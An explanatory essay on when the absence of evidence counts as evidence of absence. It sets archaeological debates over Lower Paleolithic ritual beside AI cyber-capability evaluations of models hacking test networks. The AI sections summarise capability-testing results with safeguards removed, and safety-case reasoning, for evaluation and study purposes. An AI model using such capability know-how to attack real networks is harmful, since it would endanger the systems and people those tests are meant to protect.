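# Absence of evidence in sparse records: ruling out ancient ritual and ruling out dangerous AI capabilities

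## What is the difference between no evidence and ruling out?

An inference from absence is a conclusion that something did not exist or happen, based on nobody having found a trace of it. Archaeologists make such inferences about people who left no writing. Testers of artificial intelligence (AI) make them about models that fail a test of some dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks. In both fields these inferences are sometimes sound and sometimes close to worthless, and readers often cannot tell which from the wording of a finding.

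The archaeological case comes from the Lower Paleolithic, the first and by far the longest part of the Old Stone Age. It runs from the earliest known stone tools, about 3.3 million years ago, to about 300,000 years ago. The toolmakers were hominins, the branch of the ape family that includes modern humans and their extinct relatives. They included *Homo erectus* and, late in the period, *Homo heidelbergensis*. Hominins made the simple early tools by striking one stone with another to knock off a few flakes. From nearly two million years ago, some groups also made oval and pear-shaped hand axes.

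Archaeologists use "ritual" to mean, roughly, a formal, repeated act with a symbolic or religious purpose. They cannot watch ancient rituals, so they look for traces that rituals might have left. Goods or pigment in a grave are a good sign, because someone who only wanted to get rid of a body would not have added them. An object that someone carved or coloured for no practical purpose is also a good sign. Archaeologists have no clear traces of this kind from most of the Lower Paleolithic, but the archaeologist Gregory Wightman notes that the record is too limited to rule ritual out thoroughly.

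Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, set OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a series of hacking challenges against real software and hardware, graded from Easy to Elite. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives success rates of 63% on the Easy challenges, 30% on the Medium ones and 39% on the Hard ones. The model solved none of the Elite challenges, and neither did an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Does that mean GPT-6 Astra cannot solve such challenges, or only that it did not solve them this time? The same question applies to *Homo erectus* and ritual.

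### What an AI capability evaluation consists of

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could enable serious harm. Testers cannot let a model attack a real power station to find out whether it has one, so they approach the question in steps. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out these steps for cyberattacks to show what an inability argument would look like. An inability argument is a structured case that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing.

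The first step in the template by Goemans and colleagues is to describe a threat, including the attacker, the method and the target. In one of their examples, a person without technical training uses the model to find and exploit software weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice would. The second step is to choose proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler substitutes for the dangerous one. For hacking, the usual choice is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. The testers then run the model on the tasks and compare its score with a threshold. Goemans and colleagues use a human threshold: the model must not enable the untrained person to do the proxy tasks as well as the apprentice. Every step rests on an assumption, for instance that the practice systems resemble real ones, and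 developers who use the template must write these assumptions down and defend them.

A worked example is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government. AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the company Anthropic, capture-the-flag challenges at several levels, with repeated runs because a model may succeed on one and fail on the next. The model succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

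AISI also tested Mythos Preview on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many linked steps. The first, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. Going from reconnaissance to full takeover takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It took over the whole network in three of them and completed 22 steps on average. The second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview could not complete it.

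### Four statements that "no evidence" can cover

A writer can truthfully say there is "no evidence of" something after a thorough search, a careless one, or no search at all. *Inference from absence* (Wallach 2019), a study of how archaeologists reason from missing finds, mentions an everyday inference that helps distinguish these cases. Someone sees that a woman's car is not in the car park and concludes that she must be elsewhere. How good that inference is depends on what the speaker did before making it.

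Suppose the speaker has not been near the car park today. He can only say "we did not look", and he has learned nothing new about his colleague. AISI was in the same position in April with well-defended networks. Its ranges had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off security alerts, so AISI wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

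Now suppose he glanced out of a window that overlooks one corner of the car park. He can truthfully say that he looked and found nothing, but we don't know whether he could have seen the car from there. The Cooling Tower result is similar. AISI warned that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range, so its failure does not necessarily show that it is bad at attacking industrial systems. The headline "AI model fails industrial hacking test" would have been accurate, but most readers would have concluded that the model is bad at such attacks, which AISI had not found.

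If a man searches every row of the office car park without finding his colleague's car, and knows that she nearly always drives, he can go beyond "we found no evidence that she is at her desk" and say "what we found counts against it". He would expect to see the car if she were there, so its absence is evidence that she isn't, though she may have taken the bus.

"It is excluded to a stated degree" needs a number and the conditions under which the number holds. Suppose his records show that her car was there on 190 of her last 200 days at work. If she were in today, a full search of the car park would fail to find her car about one time in twenty. The chance that she is in after such a search is a different number, because it also depends on other evidence, such as whether he spoke to her in the corridor five minutes ago. Claims about AI models can also take this form. AISI's *How fast is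 autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates how well Claude Sonnet 4.5 would do in AISI's own setup, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens for each task. If a human expert would need 16 minutes for a hacking task, the model should succeed in about four attempts out of five, provided the task resembles those in AISI's collection. That estimate is about what a model can do, but a claim about what a model cannot do needs the same details, and "the model failed our tests" doesn't include any of them.

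### Being able to do something and doing it

A capacity is something that a creature or system is able to do, whether or not it ever does it. Someone who can swim still can after a winter without swimming. Archaeologists and AI testers can't observe a capacity directly, so they rely on traces, the observable results of exercising it. For a trace to be found, the creature or system has to use the capacity, the use has to leave something that lasts, and somebody has to come across it and recognise it. A band of *Homo erectus* could have had the mental capacity for ritual but never performed one, or performed one every month and left nothing that an archaeologist would recognise.

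A model's test log has similar gaps. If a model declines to write attack code, the testers learn about its behaviour but very little about its ability. Goemans and colleagues distinguish an inability argument, that the system could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards, from a trustworthiness argument, that the system may well be able to do it but will reliably behave well. The two arguments need different evidence. Discovering that the model is a competent hacker would refute the inability argument but would not necessarily refute the trustworthiness argument.

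This is why testers who want to measure ability switch the safeguards off. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests without the public version's cyber protections, and Irregular warns readers not to treat the results as a direct measure of how people could misuse the protected model. Even a model that does not refuse may need elicitation, the effort to get its best performance.

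### Why successes and failures weigh differently

One genuine success shows that a model has the capability. Mythos Preview took over "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, and the seven failures affect only the estimate of how reliably it can do so. If its real success rate is about three in ten, AISI would have had about a 70% chance of seeing no success if it had made only one attempt.

Irregular reports many of its results as the number of challenges a model solved at least once, which suits the question of whether a model can do something at all. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of the 197 challenges in the collection that runs up to the Elite level. It also solved all 22 medium and hard "Atomic" challenges, which are narrower, well-defined tasks. GPT-6 Astra, which Irregular rates as the stronger model, solved 20 of 22 Atomic challenges. The set may have changed between the two reports, but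 if it didn't, GPT-6 Astra failed two tasks that the weaker model solved, and those failures probably don't show that it is unable to do them.

An apparent success proves something only if it is real. Wallach describes how archaeologists often disregard a single potsherd from the wrong period, because digging, erosion and rubbish pits move objects around. Even a real success proves only what took place. AISI concluded from "The Last Ones" only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access to them.

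A failure has more possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, or it may have had bad luck, too small a budget, or trouble with a part of the task unrelated to that ability. The task may even be impossible. This was a real possibility for Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, because its builders did not deliberately include a way to break in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as a test of whether a model can find and exploit its own route through a company network whose security design had been reviewed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and from that result alone an outsider could not have been sure that a route existed.

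AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two newer models both solved the range in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards off. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts the count for GPT-6.2 Astra at 12 runs out of 12. These successes do not show that GPT-5.6 Sol could have solved the range. If anything, they make its failure more informative, because we now know the range can be solved. But they do refute any broader conclusion that AI models in general could not break into a network like this one.

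A failure can also become outdated even if the model's name stays the same. By May, AISI had received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, which completed Cooling Tower in three out of ten attempts. AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability does not always require a new model release.

### Putting a number on an empty search

So a failure, or an empty trench, can be strong evidence or almost none. The likelihood ratio measures that strength. It is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival.

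Wallach gives figures for an excavation. Suppose there are 100 sites where people lived in some period and 100 where nobody did, and a careful dig has an 80% chance of finding a trace if one exists. The inhabited sites all contain traces, so the diggers find nothing at 20 of them. Ten of the uninhabited sites contain a stray object from the period, and the diggers find eight of those, so they find nothing at the other 92 sites. Finding nothing is therefore 92/20, or 4.6, times more probable if nobody lived there. Wallach rounds this to about 5 and regards it as respectable evidence.

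A poorer search might have only a 10% chance of finding a trace, as in some hunts for rare fossils. The searchers would then find nothing at 90 of the inhabited sites and 99 of the uninhabited ones. The ratio is 99/90, or 1.1, so finding nothing is barely evidence that a site was uninhabited. Both teams would still report that they searched and found no trace of habitation.

When the ratio is 1, the observation is equally probable either way and should not change anyone's mind. The April result on Cooling Tower has a ratio close to 1 on the question of whether Mythos Preview could attack industrial equipment. A model that got stuck in the range's IT sections before reaching the industrial equipment would have failed however good it was at such attacks.

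## When does missing evidence count as evidence of absence?

A ratio of exactly 1 is unusual. Most searches have at least a small chance of finding something, so an empty result is usually at least weak evidence of absence. Yet people often quote the maxim "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" as if an empty result were no evidence at all. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, used the maxim in 2002 after United Nations inspectors had failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who popularized it, used it against people who conclude that there is no intelligent life on other planets because we haven't found any.

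Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* (2024), traces the maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence at least as far back as the 1890s, when British geologists were debating how foreign-looking rocks had got to England. Most credited glaciers, but Henry Howorth suggested that Danish pirates had brought some of the rocks over as anchors. If a glacier had carried them, Howorth asked, where was its terminal moraine, the heap of debris that marks the end of a glacier's advance? Thomas Sheppard answered in 1895 that geologists had already identified a possible moraine, and that an ice sheet could have existed even without one. He quoted the maxim and credited it to another geologist, Dugald Bell.

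Two years later Bell himself argued from missing evidence. Some geologists believed that the sea had once covered the land and that the rocks had drifted in on melting ice. Bell replied that such a sea would have left traces in countless places, and that the few signs his opponents cited probably had another cause. He and Sheppard could both be right, because a sea that covered much of the country could hardly fail to leave traces, even if a glacier might not leave a recognisable moraine.

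### Why an empty search counts for something

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) uses the example of a cabin owner who wants to know whether a bear came by in the night. Suppose that a bear comes on 20 nights out of 100 and leaves visible tracks in the snow on 15 of them, and that nothing else leaves similar marks. Before she looks outside, the owner should put the chance of a visit at 20%. If she sees tracks, the chance rises to 100%. If she sees none, it falls to about 6%, because a bear came on only 5 of the 85 nights without visible tracks.

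It had to fall. The original 20% is an average of the two answers she might end up with, weighted by how often she would get each one. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis that a bear came and E for finding tracks:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(no E) × P(H given no E)

In numbers, that is 15% of 100% plus 85% of about 6%, or 20%. If one answer is above the average, the other must be below it. So if tracks are evidence of a bear, clean snow is evidence against one, and the maxim is false as it stands.

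Stephens's proof assumes that the owner isn't already certain that a bear came, that tracks are more probable if a bear came than if none did, and that she uses everything she knows. If a friend who always covers up bear tracks is staying at the cabin, clean snow is equally probable either way and should not change her mind. The same is true if she never looks outside. The proof shows only that the probability of a bear visit goes down, not by how much or what she should believe after weighing all her other evidence.

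The philosopher Elliott Sober agreed in 2009 that the maxim, taken literally, is false. He thought people keep repeating it because missing evidence often makes so little difference that it seems harmless to say it makes none. His main example was fossils. If two species share an ancestor, animals intermediate in form between them must once have existed. But fossils are so rare that failing to find one of these animals is very weak evidence against a shared ancestor.

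### How much it counts

Wallach adapted Sober's model to archaeological sites, using three probabilities. The first, p, is the chance that a site contains a trace of some period if people lived there then. The second, q, is the chance that it contains a stray trace of that period if nobody lived there then. The third, α, is the detection probability, or the chance that searchers find a trace if there is one. The model assumes that α is the same for both kinds of trace.

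At a site where people lived, the searchers find something only if a trace exists and they detect it. The chance of both is α × p, so the chance of finding nothing is 1 − αp. If nobody lived there, the same reasoning gives 1 − αq. The likelihood ratio in favour of absence is one divided by the other:

(1 − αq) / (1 − αp)

Wallach's excavation and the fossil hunt both have p = 1 and q = 0.1 and differ only in α. An archaeological survey, in which people walk across a field and look at the surface, has an α between theirs. A low estimate of its detection probability is 0.2, which gives a ratio of about 1.2, so finding nothing on a single walk is poor evidence that nobody lived there. The table gives the ratio for these searches and for an imaginary perfect one, with q at 0.1 throughout.

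| Search | α | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt for a rare fossil | 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Surface survey | 0.2 | 1.23 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Careful excavation | 0.8 | 4.60 | 1.53 | 1.10 |
| Perfect search | 1.0 | no limit | 1.80 | 1.13 |

If p is 1, better searching makes a failure to find anything much stronger evidence of absence, and a perfect search would be conclusive. But if people who lived at a site had only a one-in-five chance of leaving a trace that lasted, even a perfect search gives a ratio of about 1.1, which is no better than the fossil hunt. Archaeologists can raise α by sieving the soil or walking the field again, but they can't raise p, because it depends on what people left behind and what has happened to it since.

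For settlements, p is usually close to 1. Wallach cites an estimate that Stone Age people made between 10 and 100 stone tools per person per year, each with a scatter of waste flakes, and stone doesn't decay. A group that stayed in one place for a generation would have left thousands of pieces. Nomads are much harder to find. Archaeologists have searched extensively for the camps of Khoe herders in southern Africa, even in areas where written accounts place them, and have found none. We know the herders existed, so p must be very low for their camps, and it may be lower still for ritual.

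The value of q matters too. Wild camels lived in the deserts of the Levant before people domesticated them, so a camel bone in an early layer may come from a wild animal. Suppose q = 0.5, p = 1 and α = 0.8. Finding a single trace then favours presence by a ratio of only 2, while finding nothing favours absence by a ratio of 3. This helps explain why archaeologists often disregard a single stray potsherd.

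Even a good ratio may not settle a question, because it only multiplies the odds someone started with. An archaeologist who thought a site equally likely to have been inhabited or empty would be about 82% sure it was empty after a careful excavation found nothing. A colleague who had been 90% sure that people lived there, perhaps because of written records, should still be about 66% sure.

### "If it were true, I would have heard"

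The philosopher Douglas Walton described the reasoning as an argument in three steps: I have no evidence that something is true; if it were true, I would have evidence; therefore it is false. The argument works only if the second step is true. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg reached much the same condition from everyday reasoning of the form "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". Catherine Hundleby, in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, treats Goldberg's account as a special case of Walton's.

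Goldberg's 2022 newspaper commentary *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* describes a friend who got the middle step wrong. When Goldberg mentioned that extreme global poverty had fallen significantly over the previous two decades, the friend denied it because he thought he would have heard. But the fall had received relatively little news coverage. If we haven't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed, it almost certainly hasn't, but conditions in the local prison could have changed completely without the paper reporting it.

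Goldberg says that when we treat not having heard of something as evidence against it, we assume that the facts are easy to observe, that competent reporters succeed in publishing them, and that we come across the reports in our daily routine. These assumptions fit Wallach's model quite well. The first two determine p, the chance that there is a report to find, and the third determines α. If Goldberg's friend had only a one-in-ten chance of reading about falling poverty, and no chance of reading a false report of it, the fact that he hadn't heard of it gives a ratio of about 1.1.

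Walton's condition holds when α × p is close to 1. Stephens points out that the product never quite reaches 1 in practice, since a bear can visit without leaving visible tracks. Unlike Walton's condition, the formula also covers the many cases where we would probably have heard but might not have.

### What if nobody agrees on the numbers?

So far p and α have been known quantities. For much of the remote past they are guesses, and Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, bases an objection on this. In his example, an expedition searches for a fossil intermediate between two species and finds none. The probability of finding none if the animal existed depends on where it lived, how it behaved, what preyed on it, how its remains could have fossilized, and whether any of those fossils ended up where the expedition was digging. Different scientists will estimate this probability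 differently.

Suppose one scientist thinks the expedition had a 90% chance of finding a fossil if the animal existed, and another thinks it had a 5% chance. With no risk of a stray find, the first scientist considers the failure 10 times as likely if the animal never existed as if it did, while the second considers it only 1.05 times as likely. Both count the failure as evidence against the animal, but they disagree about whether to conclude that it never existed or dig for another ten years. Finding a fossil would have settled the disagreement by proving that the animal existed.

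Strevens suggests that people who repeat the maxim "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" could mean that missing evidence is not *objective* evidence, the sort whose weight scientists can agree on whatever else they believe. He admits that this interpretation may go too far. On this view, a failed search would be scientific evidence that something doesn't exist only if the searchers had looked everywhere.

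Strevens's objection does go too far in the case of a town. Archaeologists broadly agree that people who settle somewhere leave a lot of durable rubbish, so Wallach argues that there are few other ways to explain why a thorough excavation found none. Archaeologists don't need to agree on the exact chance of a find. If some put it at 80% and others at 95%, their likelihood ratios run from 5 to 20, and all of them have substantial evidence that nobody lived there. The objection is much more serious when the estimates run from 5% to 90%. Anyone who argues from missing evidence should therefore give the lowest detection probability that a reasonable critic might defend, and check whether the conclusion still holds.

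### Fire in Europe and the first Americans

In 2011 the archaeologists Wil Roebroeks and Paola Villa reviewed the evidence for early fire in Europe and concluded that people there did not use fire habitually until 300,000 to 400,000 years ago. This is surprising, because hominins had long been living through northern winters by then. But they pointed out that the caves with older layers contain no convincing evidence of fire, and that there are too many good sites of this kind to ignore.

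A single cave without traces of fire is very weak evidence that hominins didn't use fire, since traces can easily decay or wash away. Many such caves can be much stronger evidence. Suppose that hominins did use fire habitually, and that each of 30 caves had only a 10% chance of preserving a recognisable trace. If those chances were independent, there would be only about a 4% chance of finding no traces in any of the caves. But if some process destroyed the traces of every fire above a certain age, the chances would not be independent, and 30 empty caves would be no stronger evidence than one.

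The other argument concerns the first people in the Americas. For many years most archaeologists believed that nobody had lived there before about 13,500 years ago, a view known as "Clovis first" after the makers of a distinctive type of stone spear point. They believed this partly because archaeologists had worked at many places in the Americas and found nothing older. Later discoveries at other sites have strongly challenged this view.

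Each empty site may have been good evidence that nobody had lived at that site. Concluding that nobody had lived anywhere in the Americas takes a second inference, which can be weak even if the excavators made no mistakes where they dug. Suppose that there were 10,000 places where early people might have camped, that they actually camped at 20 of them, and that archaeologists chose 200 places at random and searched them perfectly. They would miss all 20 camps about two times in three. Finding nothing would therefore be only about 1.5 times as likely if the continent were empty as it would be if those 20 camps existed, even though all 200 local conclusions were correct.

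Roebroeks and Villa also generalized from searched sites to a whole continent, but their argument is better because their claim was about habitual fire use. If fire was part of daily life, its traces should turn up at a fair share of the places where people lived, so a sample of those places is a reasonable test. The discovery of one hearth from 600,000 years ago would not refute their claim, since it might show only that somebody once kept a fire going. "Clovis first" was the claim that there was no earlier site at all, so a single genuine one was enough to refute it. A single success would likewise refute most claims that an AI model cannot do something.

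Sometimes archaeologists can check the remaining places. In the 1930s Judith Marquet-Krause excavated Et-Tell, a mound in Palestine that scholars generally identified with the biblical city of Ai. She found essentially nothing from the Middle or Late Bronze Age, and many scholars concluded that the conquest of Ai described in the Book of Joshua had not happened. A defender of the story could have replied that Ai was somewhere else. Three decades later Joseph Callaway dug more of Et-Tell, with the same result, and then made test excavations at several alternative locations. None of them had been inhabited in the relevant period either. Callaway could check the alternatives because there were only a few, but archaeologists can't excavate all of the Americas.

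### Is probability the wrong way to look at it?

Brewer thinks the approach of Sober and Wallach, which he calls the Probabilistic View, is incomplete. On that view, missing evidence is strong evidence of absence only when we had good reason to expect a find. But scientists who study the remote past rarely have such a reason, yet they still argue from missing evidence.

His example is the question of when plate tectonics, the movement of large slabs of the Earth's outer shell, began. Geologists' answers range from about four billion years ago to less than one billion. Some look for blueschist and rocks formed under extremely high pressure, because both are thought to form only where one plate slides beneath another. They also look for ophiolites, pieces of ocean floor that moving plates have pushed onto the continents. Apart from a few older ophiolites, none of these appear before the Neoproterozoic,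 the era that began about a billion years ago. The geologist Robert Stern infers that the present episode of plate tectonics began in that era.

According to Brewer, so much evidence from that long ago has disappeared that, on the Probabilistic View, this absence would be almost no use as evidence. He instead proposes a Pragmatic View, on which scientists should treat missing evidence as evidence of absence because doing so gives them a framework for investigating the assumptions that connect the past to its traces. After Stern's argument, for instance, anyone who believes in an earlier start has to explain why the blueschist is missing. Geologists have suggested that it eroded, that a hotter Earth recycled its crust faster and destroyed it, or that conditions were so different that plates moved without forming any. They can investigate each of these explanations and may learn a lot about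 the early Earth whether or not Stern is right.

Stern's own arguments fit the Probabilistic View better than Brewer's conclusion suggests. Stern argues that the rocks would have survived, which is a reason to think p is high, not that accepting their absence is useful. He says erosion should affect the rock types differently, so if it had destroyed most of the evidence, their abundances would not rise and fall together over time, but they do. He also argues that because other signs of plate tectonics survive from around two billion years ago, and evidence survives from the Neoproterozoic, evidence from the period in between should have survived too. Brewer notes possible replies to both arguments, such as a catastrophe that destroyed all the rock types equally or one that struck only in the intervening period. The missing rocks are strong evidence if Stern is right about preservation and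 weak evidence if he is wrong, however much research they have inspired.

A reason to investigate an idea is also different from a reason to believe it. A detective may check an unlikely suspect first because the suspect lives next door and the check takes five minutes. Brewer replies that his view is no more subjective than the usual Bayesian account, on which believing something to some degree just is being inclined to act as if it were true. But someone can assume a hypothesis for the length of a research project without being willing to bet on it. The opposite assumption would also work just as well here, since geologists who believe that plate tectonics began early, and that its traces have gone, have the same reasons to study erosion and the early crust.

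Brewer is right about how researchers get their values for p and α. Geologists don't start out knowing how well blueschist survives for two billion years, and they find out partly because somebody like Stern takes its absence seriously. Brewer himself says that missing evidence becomes stronger when researchers look for other explanations and find none. His view is good advice about what to investigate next, but the strength of the evidence still depends on the probabilities.

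*There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* defends some arguments from missing evidence on grounds other than probability, even where we can't assume that the truth would have come out. A criminal court, for example, acquits when the prosecution fails to prove guilt, even if a guilty person could easily have left no evidence, because convicting an innocent person is a terrible mistake. A company about to release an AI model might reasonably adopt the opposite rule and assume that the model has a dangerous ability until there is good evidence that it doesn't. These rules settle what to do when the evidence is weak, but they don't make it any stronger.

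## Why can archaeology not exclude Lower Paleolithic ritual?

The archaeological record is too limited to rule out early ritual, according to an encyclopedia's paraphrase of Wightman's *The origins of religion in the paleolithic* (2015). Wightman also examines in the book how far anyone can infer beliefs from the few material remains that survive.

Archaeology can exclude a widespread custom more easily than a single event, as with fire in Europe. Regular burials in caves should leave skeletons, whereas one ritual somewhere in three million years might leave nothing.

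### Is there really nothing before 500,000 years ago?

Researchers have proposed several signs of ritual, or of something close to it, that are more than 500,000 years old. The same encyclopedia's claim that not even the loosest evidence for ritual is that old is therefore too strong.

Manuports are unshaped stones that somebody carried to a site for no obvious purpose. In *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, Stibbard-Hawkes (2025) mentions manuports more than two million years old, from sites with very simple stone tools. He notes that some researchers see collecting them as a possible sign of ritual. But a hominin might have picked up a stone because it was shiny, or meant to make a tool from it and forgotten. Manuports would probably turn up almost as often if ritual did not exist, so they are very weak evidence for it.

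The AL 333 fossils, from near Hadar in Ethiopia, are more than three million years old. They come from at least 13 members of *Australopithecus afarensis*, a small-brained early hominin, including both adults and infants. The bones lay within about seven metres of one another. The archaeologist Paul Pettitt doubts that a single natural disaster put them there and thinks other members of the species may have moved the bodies deliberately.

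A Neanderthal skeleton from Altamura in Italy shows why the number of bodies matters. The man probably entered the cave through a shaft about 60 metres from the recess where he lay. The recess looks like a hidden grave, but he may have fallen down the shaft, crawled through the dark looking for a way out, and died there. It is much harder to believe that 13 individuals had the same accident one after another and all crawled to the same spot.

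Even if Pettitt is right about AL 333, we don't know why anyone would have moved the bodies. Chimpanzees sometimes carry their dead, so handling a corpse need not involve a ritual. Pettitt suggests in *The Palaeolithic Origins of Human Burial* that modern ways of thinking about the dead probably arose only at the very end of the Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700 years ago.

A carved mussel shell from Java, which archaeologists associate with *Homo erectus*, is about 540,000 to 440,000 years old, so it may also predate the supposed limit. None of these finds would convince a sceptic, but they are evidence in a loose sense, so the encyclopedia's claim is true only if "evidence" means something most archaeologists would accept.

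### Bodies in a pit, a grooved stone and broken skulls

Sima de los Huesos, the "Pit of Bones", is a small chamber at the bottom of a 13-metre shaft in a cave system at Atapuerca in northern Spain. Excavators have found the remains of at least 28 early relatives of the Neanderthals there, more than 400,000 years old, together with a single quartzite hand axe. Big Think gives the usual argument that somebody probably carried the bodies in deliberately. The skeletons lay packed together far from the entrance, with a finely made axe, and nobody seems to have lived in the cave.

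The ages of the dead strengthen this case. About 64% of them died between the ages of 11 and 20, and only one was younger than ten. Ordinary deaths in a community should include many small children and old people. The palaeontologist José María Bermúdez de Castro and his colleagues therefore argued that the survivors had chosen whose bodies to put in the pit.

The rival explanation is that the cave was a natural trap. Atapuerca is high and cold, and the people who went there may mostly have been hunting parties of teenagers and young adults. One would occasionally have died near a cave entrance, from a fall, an illness or a fight with a lion, and mud and gravity would later have carried the bones down the shaft. One such death per century would account for 28 bodies in less than 3,000 years.

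Several details fit this account. Foxes and a large cat had gnawed about half of the bones, so the bodies probably lay somewhere that animals could reach. Only six of 27 well-preserved long bones seem to have come from females, as we would expect if the hunters were mostly male. Peștera cu Oase, a cave in Romania, also contains human bones, about 40,000 years old, in a remote chamber that people apparently never entered. Its excavators concluded that natural processes had moved the bones there. On this account, the hand axe at Sima de los Huesos could have belonged to one of the dead hunters.

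But the Romanian cave contained only two people, and the hunting-party account relies on guesses about who hunted at Atapuerca and where the cave entrances used to be. Deliberate disposal remains a reasonable explanation for Sima de los Huesos, but it wouldn't establish ritual, since people might drop bodies down a shaft to get rid of the smell or keep scavengers away from camp.

The "Venus" of Berekhat Ram is a piece of volcanic rock with several grooves. Layers of volcanic ash show that it is between 230,000 and 780,000 years old, and a common estimate is 300,000 to 350,000. Some archaeologists see a woman's head and torso in it. Researchers who examined it with an electron microscope found that the grooves match those a flint tool would make, so a hominin probably cut them, though perhaps not to make a figure. Pettitt writes that the object "can hardly be described as artistically achieved",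 but he thinks it deserves further study. Even if it is a figurine, it may have had nothing to do with ritual. Hadza children in Tanzania, for example, make clay dolls.

At Lower Paleolithic sites in several regions, archaeologists have found skulls with much of the braincase broken away. Brian Hayden thinks the simplest explanation is cannibalism. Written records describe some hunter-gatherers who ate brains for spiritual reasons, so he infers that the Lower Paleolithic breakage was part of a ritual too. Ina Wunn, a scholar of religion, finds no factual support for the cannibalism. She thinks the skulls are damaged because some parts of a skeleton survive hundreds of thousands of years better than others. Even if hominins did eat brains, she argues, chimpanzees would be a better comparison, because they eat brains without any ritual.

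Wunn has the stronger argument, because Hayden has to show both that hominins broke the skulls to eat the brains and that they ate the brains for spiritual reasons. If each step has a 50% chance of being true, the chance of ritual is only 25%.

### What would living foragers leave behind?

Another approach is to take people known to have rituals and work out how much of their symbolic life an archaeologist could find. Stibbard-Hawkes, an anthropologist who does fieldwork with the Hadza, did this for three African groups: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Mbuti of the Congo and the G//ana of Botswana. All three lived mainly by hunting and gathering when ethnographers listed their belongings. They have rituals, myths, music and complex languages, and nobody doubts that their minds are fully modern.

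He listed 256 kinds of artefact, broke them down into 362 components made from 48 materials, and judged whether each material would normally last. He counted stone, bone, eggshell, metal and plastic as durable, and wood, bark, fur, fat and wax as perishable. When a material was doubtful, he classed it as durable. For example, he counted all horn as durable, although its outer sheath rots.

An artefact counted as symbolic if it was decorated, served as jewellery or a musical instrument, or had some other non-practical use. This definition was also generous, since it included toys. Generous definitions of both durability and symbolism made it harder to reach the conclusion that these groups would leave little evidence.

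Many of the durable objects contained glass, metal or plastic that the groups had got by trade. Paleolithic people had no such materials, so Stibbard-Hawkes also estimated how much would last without them. The table gives his results for artefacts with no traded parts. The brackets show 90% credible intervals, which have a 90% chance of containing the true value under his statistical model.

| | Hadza | Mbuti | G//ana |
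|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of artefact in the full list | 90 | 97 | 69 |
| Chance that an artefact has a durable part | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Chance that a symbolic artefact has a durable part | 0.13 (0.04–0.22) | 0.06 (0.01–0.11) | 0.34 (0.11–0.56) |
| Durable symbolic artefacts | Bone beads; ostrich eggshell beads | Ritual horn | Eggshell headband, waistband and necklace; dancing rattle |

Only seven durable symbolic artefacts are left, and some of them might not help an archaeologist much. The rattle contains eggshell fragments that nobody would easily recognise as human work. The Mbuti horn can be ivory or antelope horn but is often wood or bamboo, and a settlement typically has just one. The other five are all beads or made of beads. The Hadza no longer use ostrich eggshell, and have traditionally made beads from twigs, tubers and acacia pods.

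Stibbard-Hawkes checked each traded object to see whether traded materials had replaced stone and bone in symbolic objects, which would make the groups' ancestors look less archaeologically visible than they were. Metal had mostly replaced stone and bone in tools for hunting, food and manufacture. In symbolic objects, the alternatives to traded materials were mostly perishable.

Their burials would give an archaeologist little more evidence. The Hadza and the Mbuti sometimes leave a dead person in a hut and pull the hut down over the body. The Hadza may also put the body in a shallow hole, such as one dug by an anteater, and sometimes turn the body to face a high mountain or the sunset. Neither group marks its graves or leaves many goods in them.

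### Why a rate of 6% does not mean a 94% chance of leaving nothing

The table's figure of 0.06 for the Mbuti is an estimate for one *kind* of artefact. It does not mean that the Mbuti as a people would have a 94% chance of leaving no symbolic trace. Stibbard-Hawkes notes that his analysis ignores how often people made each thing, so he counted a necklace once whether a group made one or ten thousand.

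Suppose a people's only durable symbolic artefacts were eggshell beads. They made 10,000 a year for 1,000 years, and each bead independently had a one-in-a-million chance of lasting and reaching an archaeologist. Archaeologists could expect to find about ten of the ten million beads, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 22,000. Suppose another people's only durable symbolic artefacts were horns, and they made one a year over the same period. If each horn had the same chance of discovery as a bead, archaeologists would have a 99.9% chance of finding none.

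The study makes a good case that archaeologists could miss the Mbuti, and a weaker case that they could miss the G//ana, who make several things from eggshell beads. Stibbard-Hawkes says that archaeologists using certain common criteria would probably misclassify the Mbuti, but would misclassify all three groups only if we set the beads aside. He sets them aside because he thinks making eggshell beads is a difficult invention that people can learn or lose without any change in their minds. That is a fair point about what beads tell us about minds, but people who made them would still leave beads for archaeologists to find.

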